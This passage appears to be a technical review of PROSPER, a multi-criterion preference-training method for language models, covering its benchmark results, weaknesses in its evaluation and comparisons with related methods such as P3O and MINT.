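They compared PROSPER with Viswanathan and colleagues' method of adding up weighted item scores, and with two simplified versions of PROSPER. In one, the judge gave a joint verdict on the whole checklist. In the other, the opponent was always the starting model. GPT-5-mini judged the two chat benchmarks:

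| Training | 7B: Arena-Hard | 7B: AlpacaEval | 7B: AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 3B: Arena-Hard | 3B: AlpacaEval | 3B: AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 | 20.6 | 24.1 | 12.8 |
| Weighted checklist | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 | 22.8 | 26.2 | 11.6 |
| PROSPER, joint verdict | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 | 22.9 | 24.7 | 7.4 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 51.2 | 33.6 | 25.1 | 34.8 | 20.0 |
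| PROSPER | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 | 26.0 | 35.8 | 20.9 |

PROSPER had the highest score in five of the six columns. Qwen3-14B also chose the 7B model's answers over the untrained model's about three quarters of the time, and over the checklist model's about two thirds of the time. This is weaker evidence, because Qwen3-14B had also supplied the training signal.

Other abilities changed little. The average over five tests of instruction following, knowledge and reasoning fell from 72.6 to 71.7 for the 7B model and from 65.6 to 64.7 for the 3B model.

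The paper gives no margins of error and lists a single random seed, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance. Before each round of training, the researchers kept only the answer pairs with the largest differences in g, and they used Arena-Hard scores to choose how many to keep. This gives PROSPER an advantage on that benchmark.

The comparison with the weighted checklist on length-corrected AlpacaEval also looks too favourable to PROSPER. Zhang and colleagues retrained that baseline and got 17.2, while the model that Viswanathan and colleagues released scores 28.1. Zhang and colleagues call the two models' performance comparable, but on this measure, using the released model as the baseline cuts PROSPER's lead from 20 points to less than 10.

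### Which part of the method helps?

For the 7B model, the version with joint verdicts does as well on AlpacaEval as the full method. So most of the gain over the weighted checklist there must come from something other than judging the criteria separately, perhaps from comparing answers in pairs instead of grading them one at a time. But for the 3B model, separate verdicts make a large difference.

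The full method's opponent, which comes from a formula and needs no training, adds less. Replacing it with the starting model lowers the Arena-Hard score by 1.6 points for the 7B model and 0.9 points for the 3B model. The opponent probably adds less because the researchers represented it with only two sampled answers, so it can only shift weight between those two, whatever the value of β.

The experiments lack a more important comparison, with a version that keeps the separate pairwise verdicts but averages them instead of taking the worst. Without it, the experiments can't show that focusing on the weakest criterion is better than a plain average. The researchers also averaged the judge's verdicts over checklist items when they computed win rates, so it is unclear whether the trained model improved on its weakest items. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

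### Comparing with a fixed opponent

Using a fixed opponent has a theoretical weakness that the benchmarks may not reveal. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) maximises the win rate on one main criterion while requiring minimum win rates on the others, all measured against the policy that wrote the answers in the training data. Each answer then has one win rate per criterion, and ranking answers by a single number can't represent cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

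But the result can be a poor choice when preferences are cyclic. In the first example of three models, the best reply to a fixed opponent A is always C, which wins 80% of its comparisons with A but only 30% of those with B.

Agnihotri and colleagues set a minimum win rate on each criterion except the main one, and penalize the policy with strength τ for moving away from the reference model. For an answer with win rate p on the main criterion and q₁, q₂, … on the others, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability by a constant times exp((p + λ₁q₁ + λ₂q₂ + …)/τ). Training raises each λ when the win rate on its criterion is below the minimum. To allow for errors in limited data, they apply the minimums to cautious estimates of the win rates.

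In practice, they set each minimum to a fraction of what the model achieved a number of steps earlier. This saves the developer from guessing a feasible value, but the method then doesn't enforce a minimum that the developer chose. The reference model also changes during training, so the penalty doesn't tie the final model to the first one.

They tested their method on five language models, with five runs each, and used reward models to score the answers. With Zephyr-7B, their method scored 0.53 on helpfulness and 0.51 on harmlessness, compared with 0.45 and 0.48 for PARM, an earlier method that needs weights from the user. Standard deviations were between 0.01 and 0.03. With Mistral-7B, PARM was slightly better on helpfulness and equal on harmlessness. When they added humour as a third criterion for Zephyr-7B, their method led on helpfulness and humour, but PARM led on harmlessness, 0.23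 to 0.17.

### Why limit the opponent at all?

PROSPER's guarantee weakens as the opponent moves away from the starting model. For a given prompt, the model's win rate on every criterion is at least V minus the opponent's penalty. In the drain example, the winner's V is about 0.47. An opponent that always gives A has a penalty of 0.27, so the model is guaranteed a win rate of only 19% against it, although it wins 30% on its weaker criterion. Zhang and colleagues don't report the β they used, so readers can't make this calculation for their trained models.

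Gupta and colleagues argue that limiting opponents, apart from any effect on computation, can keep a cautious learner from giving answers that nobody has compared with the alternatives. Suppose annotators always prefer answer 1 to answer 2, but nobody has compared either with answer 3. A cautious learner that assumes the worst about the missing comparisons has to prepare for an opponent that gives answer 3. Its only safe defence is to give answer 3 as well, and the best cautious policy does so half the time. If the opponent may only use answers that the data cover, the learner picks answer 1.

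They prove that the policy learned against limited opponents wins at least about half of its comparisons with every policy that the data cover well. The starting model in PROSPER plays a similar role to the data here, but its answers are a good guide only if the judge evaluates them reliably.

### Trusting the judge

PROSPER treats its judge's verdicts as correct. It also penalises only the opponent for moving away from the starting model, whereas standard RLHF penalises the model being trained. Training in small steps for only two rounds limits how far the model can drift, but nothing in the objective stops it from moving towards answers that exploit the judge's mistakes.

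Style appears to explain part of the gain. On Arena-Hard, correcting for style shrinks the 7B model's improvement from 6.8 points to 1.9. On AlpacaEval, correcting for length shrinks it from 18.3 points to 12.3.

Gupta and colleagues address this problem for a single criterion. Their algorithm, P3O, considers every preference model that fits the human comparisons nearly as well as the best one, and trains the policy against whichever is worst for it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as training against multiple judges, though the judges aren't a fixed panel. In practice, P3O alternates between updating the policy to win more comparisons and updating a preference model to score the policy lower while staying close to its original predictions on the data. The policy's opponent in these comparisons is an average of its own recent versions, so PROSPER's fixed-opponent version is not a test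 of P3O.

P3O was tested on summaries and on answers from a chat assistant, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the evaluator. In summarisation, P3O won 63% to 66% of comparisons with three standard methods, and its summaries were about as long as the ones people had preferred in the data.

On the assistant task, Nash-EMA, a game-based method that treats its preference model as accurate, beat P3O 67% to 33%. Nash-EMA's answers were around one and a half times as long as P3O's, and more than half were lists. When Gupta and colleagues asked the evaluator to reward conciseness as well, P3O did much better. Two different judges, one used in training and the other in testing, can therefore both favor long answers. This is also a risk when Qwen3-14B is the judge in training and GPT-5-mini is the judge in testing.

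A cheaper precaution is to find where several preference models disagree and ask people about those cases. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) checked a group of such models against a stronger judge. The group's average verdict was wrong on 29.7% of the comparisons flagged for disagreement and 19.4% of all comparisons. Disagreement is a useful warning, but it can't reveal mistakes that all the models share.

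### One bad criterion can take over

A plain average over ten checklist items gives each item a tenth of the weight, whereas PROSPER can give one item all of it. Suppose a user asks for a detailed explanation, and the language model that writes the checklist mistakenly adds "Does the answer fit in one sentence?" As long as the model being trained scores lowest on this item, every update for that prompt favours shorter answers.

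A checklist item that every answer satisfies can stop the model from learning from a prompt. For example, if the item asks whether the answer is in English and every answer is, a consistent judge calls a tie each time and the item's score stays at 50%. Once the model scores above 50% on every other item, this one becomes its weakest criterion, and it provides no training signal because all answers are equally good on it. In a weighted sum, the same item would add a constant and have no effect.

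Noise can also make the algorithm select the wrong item. Suppose the model's true win rate is 50% on each of ten items, and sampling gives each estimate an independent standard error of 10 points. The lowest estimate will then be about 35% on average, and the algorithm will train on that item even though the model does no worse on it than on the others. With two answers from each side, the estimates may well be this noisy.

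*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) raises a related objection to methods that train on the single worst set of weights on the criteria. These methods reward improvement only at that set, which can change suddenly as the model changes. In the drain example, it jumps from harmlessness to helpfulness after one update. The paper instead proposes an adversary that spreads its choice over a range of weights and gradually shifts it towards those on which the model does worst.

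*MINT* (2026) takes the minimum of only two broad scores, each a weighted average of three narrower criteria, so a badly written criterion can distort one of the scores but can't determine it alone. The judge's instructions also include examples in which the two scores differ, to make one less likely to influence the other.

Other researchers try to improve the criteria themselves. *RubricOpt* (2026) alternates between training a model on a written rubric and having the trained model revise the rubric. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewards both when the resulting scores rank two answers as people did. This could catch the one-sentence item if people usually chose the detailed answer. But it relies on overall human preferences to correct the separate criteria, so it would also penalise a sound safety criterion whenever people preferred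 the riskier answer.
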